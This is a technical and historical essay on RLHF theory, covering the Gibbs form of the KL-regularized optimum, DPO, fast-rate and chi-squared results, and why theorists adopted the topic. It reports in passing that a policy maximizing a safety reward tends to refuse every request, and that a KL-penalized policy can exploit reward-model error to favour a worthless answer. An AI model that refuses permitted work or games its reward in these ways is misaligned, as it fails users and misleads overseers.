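For a single prompt, the regularized value $J_\beta(\pi)$ is the policy's average reward minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. To find its maximum, multiply each reference probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and rescale so that the results add up to 1:

$$\pi^\star(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

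Taking logarithms gives $r(y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^\star(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+\beta\log Z$. Substituting this into the regularized value gives

$$J_\beta(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$$

The divergence is zero when $\pi=\pi^\star$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^\star$ is the only optimum. Physicists call it a Gibbs distribution.

Suppose the reference policy assigns probability 0.9 to Jacob Zuma, which earns reward 0, and 0.1 to Cyril Ramaphosa, the correct answer, which earns reward 1. At $\beta=0.5$ the two weights are 0.9 and $0.1e^2\approx0.74$, so the best policy outputs Ramaphosa about 45% of the time. At $\beta=0.1$ the second weight is about 2,200, and the share rises to more than 99.9%. The penalty at $\beta=0.5$ is so severe that a policy that always outputs Ramaphosa has a regularized value of $1-0.5\log10\approx-0.15$, lower than the reference policy's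 0.1.

Without the KL penalty, the best policy gives the highest-reward answer every time. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is the wrong target for a language model, which should produce varied answers. They add that a policy that maximizes a reward for safety tends to refuse every request.

### Direct preference optimization

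In May 2023, Rafailov and coauthors used the same formula in reverse. If each reward function has a best policy, then each policy is the best one for some reward function, and that reward is $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ plus a constant for the prompt. The constant cancels when we subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

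$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the example with $\beta=0.5$, the best policy's implicit reward is $0.5\log(0.45/0.1)\approx0.75$ for Ramaphosa and $0.5\log(0.55/0.9)\approx-0.25$ for Zuma. The difference is 1, the true reward gap. An engineer can therefore train the policy directly on comparisons by ordinary gradient descent, without a reward model or PPO.

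DPO greatly reduced the computing resources that experiments needed. According to Xiong's lecture slides, PPO has to keep four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and a critic that predicts future reward. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues also complained that PPO was unstable and that few outsiders had reproduced OpenAI's success with it. With DPO, a university group could prove a theorem, change the loss accordingly and test the result on a model with a few billion parameters.

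DPO also simplified the theory. Theorists who studied the two-stage method usually assumed an oracle that finds the best policy for any reward. DPO turns the procedure into one maximum likelihood problem, so standard bounds for such problems apply to the policy's implicit reward. Theorists still have to assume that training finds the minimum of the loss.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that two-stage RLHF and DPO agree only under favorable conditions. The paper first assumes unlimited data. If the reward model can represent the true reward and the language model can represent the best policy, both methods find that policy. If the language model is too limited, two-stage RLHF still finds the best policy available, but DPO may not, because it looks for the policy whose implied preferences best match the data, and a close match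 doesn't guarantee a high value. If the reward model is too limited, DPO has the advantage, since two-stage RLHF optimizes the wrong reward. This could easily happen in practice. OpenAI, for example, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. If both models are too limited, either method can do better. When the two models have exactly the same limits, the methods tie, and a version of DPO that keeps collecting new comparisons can beat both.

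With limited data, two-stage RLHF can outperform DPO even if both models are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a task with $d$ features, only $k$ of which affect the reward. DPO's error is at least of order $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity has an error of at most order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. For 4,096 features, 10 relevant ones and 5,000 comparisons, these bounds are about 0.8 and 0.13, ignoring constants. Beyond roughly 200,000 comparisons, the first expression is smaller, so the bounds no longer show that DPO does worse.

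### Adding the penalty to the bandit

Zhu and colleagues compared their learned policy with the one that earns the highest reward. In December 2023, Xiong and colleagues changed the target to the regularized value and kept nearly everything else, including the linear reward, the Bradley-Terry model, the confidence set and pessimism. They describe their offline proof as "rather standard" apart from how it handles the KL penalty and randomized policies.

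They also studied learners that can request new comparisons. In each round, one policy gives the best answers under the current reward estimate. A second policy stays fairly close to the first, but its answers differ in directions the data barely cover. The proof uses the elliptical potential lemma from linear bandits, which serves the same purpose as the eluder dimension. With $d$ features, about $d$ rounds of $d/\epsilon^2$ comparisons each are enough to come within $\epsilon$ of the best regularized value, up to logarithmic factors.

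This work mostly adapted existing tools, but it led to a working method. Xiong and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly on new preference data, and a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way won about 35% of its comparisons on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark, ahead of many larger models.

### Faster learning

The $1/\epsilon^2$ rate is the same as for a bandit without a penalty. In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier theorists had borrowed bandit techniques and neglected the penalty's effect. They proved that the penalty reduces the data requirement to order $1/\epsilon$ once $\epsilon$ is small.

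The formula for the regularized value shows why. A learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best one by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\hat\pi\,\|\,\pi^\star)$. In the Zuma example at $\beta=0.5$, a policy learned by overestimating the reward gap by 0.1 outputs Ramaphosa 50% of the time instead of 45%, and loses about 0.0025 points. If the overestimate is 0.05, the loss is about 0.0006. Halving the error divides the loss by four because the regularized value is flat at its maximum. The squared error of a reward estimate typically falls like $1/n$, so the loss does too. The older proofs bounded the loss by the error itself, which falls like $1/\sqrt n$.

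The learner needs about $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ observations instead of $1/\epsilon^2$, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the reward class. For $\beta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.001$, that is 10,000 instead of a million. Zhao and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, every algorithm needs at least the smaller of the two amounts, up to a constant.

The algorithm collects one batch of answers from the reference policy, trains an interim policy, and collects a second batch from the interim policy. The size of the first batch depends on how well the reference policy covers the possible answers, but not on $\epsilon$. Poor coverage therefore adds a fixed number of samples instead of multiplying the total. When people give comparisons instead of scores, both batches grow by a factor that is exponential in the range of rewards, as in most theory based on the Bradley-Terry model.

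The improvement is partly due to an easier target. At $\beta=0.5$, a policy that names Zuma 55% of the time counts as perfect. Someone who wants nearly the highest true reward has to make $\beta$ about as small as $\epsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor, and then $1/(\beta\epsilon)$ is about $1/\epsilon^2$ again. So the theorem shows that engineers who have already settled on a fixed penalty need less data than bandit theory had implied, but not that the penalty reduces the data needed to find good answers.

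Two papers in February 2025 extended the result. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Sharp Analysis of Offline Policy Learning for f-Divergence-Regularized Contextual Bandits*, obtained the faster rate from a fixed dataset that covers only the best policy. They reused the lower confidence bounds of offline reinforcement learning, but that field's standard breakdown of the loss adds up the penalties for uncertainty and does not account for the flat maximum. They therefore needed a new argument that combines pessimism with the curvature of the KL term. They also proved that the dependence on coverage is unavoidable.

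Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studied a learner that chooses its own data. They kept the classic principle of optimism, under which the learner treats uncertain answers as being as good as the data plausibly allow, and bounded regret using the eluder dimension. Their new step was to show that overestimating rewards makes the loss behave monotonically, so the loss can be bounded by the uncertainty of the policy in use. Regret then grows like $\log T$ instead of $\sqrt T$, where $T$ is the number of rounds. Between round 10,000 and round 1,000,000, $\sqrt T$ grows tenfold, while $\log T$ grows by half. They proved this for numerical rewards and left out human comparisons, because newer work on reasoning models and safety assumes that a numerical reward is available. They add that techniques from dueling bandits would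 readily extend the result to comparisons.

Even the faster rate has a precedent outside RLHF. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) credit the rate to a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and coauthors on reinforcement learning that rewards randomness in the policy.

### Why the KL penalty is weak pessimism

Engineers use the KL penalty to keep a policy away from answers that are poorly covered by the reward model's training data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues proved in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) that the penalty does this badly. They judged policies by true reward, without counting the penalty, so their result doesn't conflict with the faster rates.

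Let $\Delta(y)$ be the reward model's error on answer $y$. Labelers compared answers from the reference policy, so the average of $\Delta^2$ under that policy is small. A different policy gives other answers, and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits how much worse the average error can get:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|\Delta|\;\le\;\sqrt{C^\pi}\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Delta^2},\qquad C^\pi=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

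The coverage coefficient $C^\pi$ is the average, under the policy, of the ratio between the policy's probability of an answer and the reference policy's. It equals 1 plus twice the chi-squared divergence, as Huang and colleagues define that divergence. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio. If a policy always gives an answer that the reference policy gives once in 2,000 tries, $C^\pi$ is 2,000 but the KL divergence is only 7.6. The KL penalty is therefore far too small for large departures from the reference policy.

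Huang and colleagues illustrate this with an example that has four possible answers and 1,000 comparisons. The reference policy gives a decent answer, with reward 0.5, half the time. Another common answer has reward 0. The other two answers each have probability 1 in 2,000, and one has reward 1 while the other has reward 0. With constant probability, neither rare answer appears in the data. The reward model then cannot distinguish them and may give the score of 1 to the wrong one.

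At $\beta=0.05$, the KL-penalized policy then gives the worthless rare answer about 96% of the time, and its average true reward is about 0.02. Adding a chi-squared penalty with the same $\beta$ reduces that share to about 0.5% and raises the average true reward to about 0.50. The KL penalty lets an answer's probability grow by a factor of up to $e^{1/\beta}$, here about 485 million, while the chi-squared penalty limits the growth to a factor of order $1+1/\beta$, here 21.

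The KL penalty would work in this case with a larger $\beta$. At $\beta=0.14$, the policy loses only about 0.03 points compared with always giving the decent answer. The general claim therefore depends on a more complicated construction, for which Huang and colleagues proved that no value of $\beta$ works well.

The proposed remedy, $\chi^2$-preference optimization, changes one line of DPO. It replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio with the ratio plus its logarithm, with a cap on extreme values. The learned policy then does nearly as well as any policy that the reference policy covers well, with a shortfall of order $\sqrt{C^{\pi^\star}/n}$, where $\pi^\star$ now denotes the policy being compared against. This bound also contains a factor exponential in the range of rewards.

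The goal of competing with any well-covered policy and the use of pessimism both came from offline reinforcement learning, and the error bound for maximum likelihood was also standard. But pure chi-squared regularization can set some probabilities to exactly zero, which breaks DPO's formula for the implicit reward. Huang and colleagues kept a KL term to prevent this and proved that the combined loss is still pessimistic, even though the method uses no confidence bound or separate reward model. That proof was new, and it solved a practical problem, since earlier pessimistic algorithms were mostly impossible to run faithfully on a language model.

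They also found that if preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model and the goal is an equilibrium between two policies, no algorithm can succeed with data that cover only the equilibrium policy. The usual standard in offline theory, which requires data to cover only the target policy, therefore doesn't carry over to this case.

### Exploration and the base model

If the policy can generate new answers and people can compare them, the learner should look for good answers that the reference policy rarely gives. In 2024, Xie and coauthors proposed exploratory preference optimization (XPO), which adds one term to the DPO loss to lower the log-probability of answers drawn from the reference policy.

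Lowering those probabilities is a form of optimism. Measure rewards so that the reference policy's average is zero. The formula for the implicit reward then gives

$$\beta\log Z=-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The left side is the best regularized value available under the policy's implicit reward. Increasing the right side therefore favors, among reward functions that fit the comparisons about equally well, those that predict the most improvement. The learner tests that prediction, and people's comparisons correct it if it is wrong. Zhao, Ye and colleagues trace this kind of optimistic term to "feel-good" sampling, a bandit method from 2022. XPO's new idea was to build optimism into a loss that engineers can compute for a language model. Its guarantee still requires data of order $1/\epsilon^2$.

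Several groups had tried to make offline DPO pessimistic by using the opposite sign, which raises the probability of reference answers. Huang and colleagues proved that this doesn't give the desired guarantee unless the set of available policies is convex, which it isn't for language models.

Deliberate exploration may be less necessary than it seems. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* showed that a learner can achieve regret of order $\log T$ by always using its current reward estimate, without optimism or pessimism. The KL penalty stops any answer's probability from falling too far below its reference level, so the policy keeps sampling the answers the base model would give. However, for rewards between 0 and 1, the regret bound includes a factor of about $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 at $\beta=0.1$.

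All of this relies on the base model giving good answers often enough. Coverage can fail badly for long texts. In an example from Xiong's slides, the probability of an answer under Mistral-7B was on average about $e^{80}$ times its probability under Gemma-2B. With a coverage coefficient that large, a bound of order $\sqrt{C/n}$ would be useless for any dataset smaller than about $10^{34}$ comparisons. The coefficient is much smaller for a policy that stays near its own reference policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, no answer can be more than about 22,000 times as probable under the best policy as under the reference policy, although that factor is still large.

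In 2025, Foster and coauthors separated how much data an algorithm needs from how much computation it needs. They considered algorithms that can reach good answers only by sampling from the base model, and proved that poor coverage makes every such algorithm slow even when it doesn't need more data. Their reward model and much of their analysis of data came from linear bandit theory. They were new in treating the base model as an oracle and counting each sample from it as computation, which reflects a feature of language models that ordinary bandits don't have.

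### Work from 2026

By May 2026, Ji and colleagues had nearly settled the offline problem for finite sets of prompts and answers. With $S$ prompts, $A$ answers and coverage coefficient $C$, the worst-case loss of the best possible algorithm is, up to logarithmic factors, the smaller of

$$\frac{SAC}{\beta n}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{\frac{SAC}{n}}$$

With $SAC=100$ and 10,000 observations, the two both equal 0.1 at $\beta=0.1$, and the first falls to 0.02 at $\beta=0.5$. Plain pessimism with the Gibbs formula achieves this, and most of the work went into proving the lower bound. When several answers tie for best, Fano's method and the other standard techniques give bounds that are too weak, so Ji and colleagues invented a way of pairing up hard problems and counting them. The result doesn't give a useful estimate for chatbots, because $A$ would be the number of possible texts.

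*Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (2026) reverses the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. The usual Taylor-expansion proof of the faster rate is not sufficient in this setting, so the paper decomposes the loss differently.

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, explains why simple methods work better than even the faster rates predict. Regularized regret measures how well a learner reproduces every probability in the best policy, but many users need only the top-ranked answer. Kang proves that, for this easier goal, the expected loss from a fixed dataset falls exponentially with the number of comparisons, and the total regret of a greedy online learner never exceeds a fixed bound.

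The proof assumes that, for every prompt and every reward function under consideration, one answer beats all others by a fixed margin. This is a strong assumption, since two paraphrases of the same correct answer would violate it. A compactness argument shows that the constants exist but doesn't give their size, so an engineer can't use the theorem to calculate how many comparisons to buy. Kang searched through 47 random problems to find one with a large enough margin for a simulation with six answers. In that simulation, an exponential curve fit the falling loss better than a curve proportional to $1/n$, explaining 88% of the variation on a logarithmic scale against 66%.

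### Translation and new theory

Prompts, answers, confidence sets, coverage and optimism all kept their meanings in RLHF, and even the Gibbs formula was already in textbooks. One of those textbooks is by Tong Zhang, who also devised feel-good sampling and coauthored the 2023 paper by Xiong and colleagues and three of the papers on faster rates. He and several of his collaborators were using tools they had developed themselves, which is strong evidence that technical fit helped some of the earliest entrants move quickly.

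The proofs translated less well. Borrowed arguments gave valid guarantees within a year of ChatGPT, but these were weaker than necessary, and improving the rate for RLHF took roughly another year. The analysis of curvature, the chi-squared version of DPO and the new lower bounds are real additions to the theory, and bandit theorists were well placed to make them, since each starts from a known proof and repairs the step where the KL penalty breaks it. RLHF was close enough to their existing work for them to get a first result quickly, and there were still years of work left to do.

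Theorists could more easily have kept unregularized reward as their objective, since the proofs for it already existed, so ready-made tools don't explain why they adopted the KL penalty. Xiong and colleagues added it because OpenAI, Anthropic and others used it, and they presented closeness to real practice as an advantage of their framework. From then on, engineers' choices determined which theorems people tried to prove.

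## Industry attention, public data and money

Companies made RLHF famous through their products and published its details and some of the data, and a few companies employed theorists. Each of these could have drawn theorists to the method. We can date most of them and check whether they came early enough to matter.

### What ChatGPT added

Zhu and colleagues posted their paper on January 26, 2023, 57 days after ChatGPT came out. In the introduction, they credit RLHF with ChatGPT's ability to answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes, challenge incorrect premises and reject inappropriate requests. OpenAI's launch announcement had listed the same four abilities in the same order.

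Zhu and colleagues take their technical content from InstructGPT. They outline its three-step training procedure and concentrate on how it learns a reward from rankings, including OpenAI's way of splitting those rankings into pairs. OpenAI had described all of this in March 2022, and it never published a technical paper on ChatGPT. ChatGPT therefore gave theorists a reason to write about RLHF but almost nothing new to analyze. They could have started ten months earlier from the same published details, which suggests that the attention to ChatGPT mattered.

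But 57 days is a short time for a paper this long. It covers pairs, rankings, multi-step problems and inverse reinforcement learning (inferring people's goals from their behavior), along with lower bounds and simulations. A fast team might manage that. A reader, Kihui Lee, later found mistakes in an early version's proof of the main lower bound, which could be a sign of hurry, though theory papers written without hurry contain mistakes too. The work may also have been under way before ChatGPT, with the sentence about ChatGPT's skills added near the end. Jordan had already coauthored a theory of reinforcement learning in which the learner gets a single yes-or-no signal per episode, so the group had worked on a related problem. The paper was posted on January 26, the deadline for ICML, the conference that accepted it, so the posting date is weak evidence of when the work began.

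ChatGPT was less prominent in the next papers. In *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Zhan, Uehara and colleagues listed games, language models and robots as applications. Neither their introduction nor that of Wang and colleagues mentions ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues cite InstructGPT as an example of RLHF's success and also mention robotics, recommendation systems and image generation.

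Industry's influence is easier to see in the citations. Zhan and colleagues cite nine papers for the application to language models, and researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic led seven of them. Theorists had few other sources on what RLHF looked like in practice.

Wang and colleagues cite Zhan and colleagues' paper under its original title, *Provable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. By October 2023 the last part had become "preference-based reinforcement learning", the older term among theorists. This change would be strange if the team had mainly wanted to benefit from ChatGPT's fame. It also shows that a paper's vocabulary is weak evidence of why it was written, since the same subject could go by either name.

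### Industry's lead over universities

Academic machine learning researchers had followed companies into new topics before RLHF. Hagendorff and Meding (2020), in *Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research*, searched 10,772 papers from three leading conferences held between 2015 and 2019. They sorted the papers by author affiliation and tracked two fashionable words, "adversarial" and "reinforcement". On average, companies published on these topics two years before universities did. Company papers also received more citations.

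The lag for RLHF depends on the starting point. The first theory paper to analyze OpenAI's pipeline appeared more than five years after the 2017 experiments of Christiano and colleagues, at OpenAI and DeepMind, and ten months after the InstructGPT paper. The first regret guarantee for preference-based reinforcement learning, by Novoseller and colleagues, came in 2019, which almost exactly matches the average lag of two years if one counts from the 2017 experiments. But that guarantee came out of research on dueling bandits, which had begun ten years earlier. A two-year average also doesn't show that universities were imitating companies. Companies have more computing power and may be first to reach topics that universities would have taken up anyway.

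For *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016), Work interviewed 12 researchers in universities and companies. One said of neural networks, "It's like discovering a hammer in your toolbox and then hitting everything with it." The remark describes people looking for problems to which they can apply a popular tool. Offline reinforcement learning theorists had such a tool in 2022, pessimism, so they may have taken up RLHF partly because of a fashion within theory as well as one in industry. Work acknowledges that the interviewees, who were recruited through one another's recommendations, are not a representative sample. Work also cites a 1990 survey that asked more than 700 researchers how the excitement over neural networks had affected their choice of topic. A similar survey of RLHF theorists would be better evidence of their motives than the introductions to their papers.

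Companies had commercial reasons to prefer human feedback to other kinds of safety research. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They put 31 (39%) in the category "enhancing human feedback", compared with 19 on interpreting the inner workings of models and 10 on making models robust to unusual inputs. Three papers dealt with AI systems' tendency to seek power, and none with controlling systems that might be working against their developers.

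They then considered what a company would gain from each kind of research. RLHF can protect a company's reputation, because its chatbot insults fewer users, and can help the company comply with rules on harmful content. They judged the largest gain to be a much more helpful product. They expected companies to concentrate on methods that bring quick benefits and to invest less in speculative ones such as debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge.

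The 39% overstates RLHF's own share, since the category also includes debate and feedback from AI systems. Delaney and colleagues also had to leave out unpublished work and chose not to consider the values of companies' founders and employees. Still, their analysis explains why theorists had so much RLHF material to study. Techniques that improve a product get more engineers, data and published reports than techniques that mainly limit what a product can do.

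Delaney and colleagues wrote for funders, who waste money if they pay for research that companies will do anyway. By that reasoning, an academic looking for a neglected safety problem in 2023 should have avoided human feedback. "Safety by design", which includes formal proofs that a system will behave in certain ways, accounted for only two of the 80 papers and might have suited theorists. Many theorists nevertheless chose human feedback, the area where companies were most active. Their choice was defensible because companies had published plenty of experiments on RLHF but hardly any guarantees, which left the theory neglected.

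### Public data and software

Comparisons are expensive to collect, and training a language model on them takes specialized software. A theorist who wants to test an idea on real preferences therefore depends on data and software that others share. The best-known public datasets include Anthropic's HH-RLHF, Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), UltraFeedback, PRISM and the votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed chatbots. The TRL software library, now maintained by the company Hugging Face, is used to train language models by reinforcement learning and related methods.

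| Resource | Release | Size | What it allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRL | 2020; DPO added August 2023 | Software | Running PPO, and later DPO, without writing the code from scratch |
| HH-RLHF | April 2022 | About 170,000 comparisons | Training reward models on human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness |
| SHP | February 2023 | 385,000 preferences | Studying preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments |
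| Arena votes | July 2023 (first batch) | 33,000 conversations | Ranking chatbots by users' choices |
| UltraFeedback | Autumn 2023 | 64,000 prompts with four answers each | Training on GPT-4's ratings instead of people's |
| PRISM | April 2024 | About 8,000 conversations | Studying how preferences differ between people and countries |

Only HH-RLHF and an early version of TRL existed when Zhu and colleagues wrote their paper. They used neither and ran only simulations. Wang and colleagues present theorems but no experiments, and Zhan and colleagues list an algorithm and a series of guarantees as their contributions.

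So public data did not draw the first theorists to RLHF, and a shortage of it had not kept them away earlier. HH-RLHF had been public for nine months when ChatGPT made RLHF widely known, and OpenAI had released about 65,000 comparisons of summaries in 2020. A theorist can also invent an example in an afternoon, and an invented example is often better than real data for checking a bound because the true reward is known.

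Public materials influenced at least one assumption. Zhan and colleagues score whole trajectories instead of single steps, and to justify this they cite RL4LM, a public collection of language tasks from 2022 in which every benchmark scores the finished text. A theorist working only from the older literature on robots and games might have kept step-by-step scores, which are easier to analyze.

Experiments on language models became more common once DPO had made them cheap. Xiong and colleagues tested their method on public preference data in work first posted in December 2023. In 2024, Xie and coauthors tried XPO on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, and Huang and colleagues tested their chi-squared method on OpenAI's summarization data. By then, theorists could use shared data and models to show that a change suggested by a proof had some effect on a real model.

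The newer datasets probably also brought in different people. Liu and colleagues, who built their survey around an example from PRISM, work in a biostatistics department, a statistics department and a business school. They also provide a GitHub demonstration of the whole procedure. A statistician who understands either reward modeling or arena-style evaluation can start on the other because, as they point out, both infer hidden scores from paired comparisons.

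Some of this data is a poor test of theorems about human judgment. UltraFeedback contains the ratings of a single AI model, which may be more consistent than a crowd of people and may share the biases of the models it rates. A Reddit vote depends on who saw the comment. PRISM is better suited to studying disagreement, but it appeared more than a year after the first papers, so it can explain only the field's later growth.

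### Who paid

Eight papers from 2023 and 2024 illustrate where the money came from. Because they are prominent papers picked from a much larger literature, their funding may not be representative.

The three earliest papers came from universities. Zhu and colleagues worked at Berkeley, Zhan and colleagues at Princeton and Cornell, and Wang and colleagues at Princeton. Company researchers appear from October 2023, when Azar and coauthors at Google DeepMind published *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, an analysis of DPO and its weaknesses. Munos and coauthors, also mostly at DeepMind, followed in December with a paper on Nash learning from human feedback. Xiong and colleagues worked mainly at the University of Illinois. Academics and Microsoft researchers collaborated on both 2024 papers, one on XPO and the other on chi-squared regularization.

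In this small group, university theorists took up RLHF before company theorists did. The DeepMind authors also had experience in theory. Azar and Munos had published a well-known algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning in 2017, and Wang and colleagues use it in the first worked example of their reduction. DeepMind already employed such theorists when chatbots became the industry's main product. That may have made it easy for them to change subject, and the company's interests could have encouraged them to.

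Some of the academic money dated from 2019. Zhu and colleagues thank the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for two awards, IIS-1901252 and CCF-1909499. NSF award numbers begin with two digits for the year, so both appear to date from 2019. According to Grantome, a website that copies public grant records, IIS-1901252 was worth $755,000 and ran from August 2019 to July 2023. It funded work on high-dimensional statistics, which deals with data that have nearly as many features as observations, or more.

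The abstract's goals are to determine how well classical methods perform on such data, correct them where samples are scarce, design efficient algorithms that reach the best possible accuracy, and identify cases where no efficient algorithm can. It lists applications in large-scale machine learning, DNA sequencing, genetic disease and natural language processing, but does not mention human feedback or safety. The analysis of RLHF by Zhu and colleagues still fits this description surprisingly well, because they show that a classical estimator fails when data are scarce, correct it, and prove that the correction is close to the best possible.

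The "CCF" in CCF-1909499 stands for NSF's division of Computing and Communication Foundations. An NSF call for proposals from around that time, *Computing and Communication Foundations (CCF)*, lists four core programs, none of them specifically about AI safety: algorithms, communications and information, emerging technologies, and software and hardware.

Wang and colleagues thank NSF for award IIS-2107304 and the US Office of Naval Research for N00014-22-1-2253. By the same reading of the award numbers, the first dates from 2021 and the second from the fiscal year that ended in September 2022. All four awards therefore came before ChatGPT and could not have been a response to it.

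Money of this kind helps explain how theorists could take up RLHF so quickly, though not why they chose it. A researcher with a broad grant for statistical theory can start on a new topic the same week, without writing a proposal and waiting months for a decision. The Berkeley team had used that freedom before. *Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022) studied how to estimate from corrupted data, and a few months later the same three researchers were working on chatbots.

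Two large programs that earmarked money for safety came too late to fund the first papers, which Zhu, Zhan and Wang and their colleagues had all posted by the end of June 2023. NSF announced Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the foundation Open Philanthropy in early 2023 and made its first awards, worth $10.9 million, that autumn. OpenAI announced its Superalignment Fast Grants in December 2023, with $10 million for research on controlling AI systems more capable than people. These programs could have paid for some of the work from 2024, and the UK's Alignment Project, which dates from 2025, could have paid only for later work.

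Earlier funding for AI safety could have contributed. Open Philanthropy helped found a center for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016, and a theorist there who wanted to work on the subject could have turned to it for support. But Zhu and colleagues, like Wang and colleagues, named only awards from ordinary public funders.

Acknowledgements also miss some of the ways money can affect a choice of topic. Hagendorff and Meding found that 15% to 20% of purely academic papers named a company in their acknowledgements, with no clear trend over the five years. Only three of the more than 10,000 papers they searched contained an explicit statement about conflicts of interest. Hagendorff and Meding list job offers, consulting and startups among the sources of bias, and papers rarely mention any of these. A doctoral student who wrote about RLHF in 2023 could reasonably expect it to help in getting a job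 at an AI company, and that future salary may have been the clearest financial incentive.

### Doable problems and bandwagons

The sociologist Joan Fujimura studied a comparable rush among cancer researchers. In *Constructing "Do-able" Problems in Cancer Research* (1987), Fujimura asked why scientists take up some problems and leave others that seem just as important. Fujimura's answer was that a problem becomes doable when work at three levels fits together. The experiment must be feasible with known techniques, the laboratory must have the staff, time and money for it, and people outside the laboratory, such as funders and other scientists, must want the result.

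In early 2023, RLHF met all three conditions for a learning theorist. The proofs extended existing ones, and a few people could finish a paper between two conference deadlines on a grant they already had. After ChatGPT, reviewers and students also needed no persuading that the subject mattered. Ten months earlier, the first two conditions had largely held, but reviewers and students had been much less convinced of the subject's importance.

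Fujimura's *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (1988) examined what happens when many laboratories commit to the same approach within a short time. In the early 1980s, many cancer laboratories were adopting the theory that normal genes can turn into cancer genes, along with recombinant DNA techniques for isolating and copying those genes. Researchers could use the theory to decide what to look for, and the techniques had become standard enough for newcomers to learn. Laboratories that adopted both could produce a steady supply of doable problems, and each laboratory that joined gave others more reason to do the same.

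RLHF theory grew in a similar way once it had started. Zhu and colleagues ended their paper with open questions about how to analyze the whole training procedure, how to handle other models of human choice, and what happens when the features change during training. Four months later, Zhan and colleagues presented their own paper largely as an answer to the limits of Zhu's, which covered only linear rewards and known environments. They described Zhu's paper as the only earlier work with guarantees for learning from a fixed set of preferences. A theorist who had never used ChatGPT could have found a problem to work on in either paper. DPO, TRL and the public datasets also gave newcomers standard tools, and surveys such as Liu and colleagues' now teach the theory and the tools together.

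The comparison fits the beginning of RLHF theory less well. In Fujimura's account, laboratories joined because the theory and the techniques were available as a package. The first RLHF theorists started before most of the tools were available and proved their theorems without them. They already had the theory and took only a description of a procedure from industry. Molecular biologists also promoted their approach to other cancer researchers, whereas OpenAI had not published InstructGPT to recruit statistical learning theorists.

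Theorists could also enter RLHF more easily than cancer laboratories could switch to recombinant DNA. A laboratory had to buy materials and retrain its staff, which gave it a reason to stay, while a theorist needed only a few weeks of reading. This helps explain the rapid start, but it also means that theorists had little to lose by moving on when engineers adopted another method.

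## Safety concern as a motive

Researchers use the word "alignment" for goals that have little in common, and a theorist can pursue some of them without worrying about danger. The word's appearance in so many papers on RLHF therefore doesn't show that all of the theory is safety research.

### What people mean by alignment

For many researchers, aligning a chatbot means getting it to do what users ask, such as summarizing a bank customer's yearly spending on one page. A chatbot that ignores instructions is a bad product, but it seldom hurts anyone. OpenAI used "align" in this sense in the title *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, and so do Xiong and colleagues when they say their theory matches "current alignment practices".

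Other researchers use "safety" to mean preventing everyday harms, such as a chatbot insulting customers, inventing fees or giving worse advice to people who write in a regional dialect. Anthropic researchers proposed "helpful, honest, and harmless" as criteria in 2021. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) objects that Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide what these words meant, and that the less harmful of two answers may still be harmful. The statistics have the same limitation, since comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant, and so no number of comparisons can show that an answer is acceptable.

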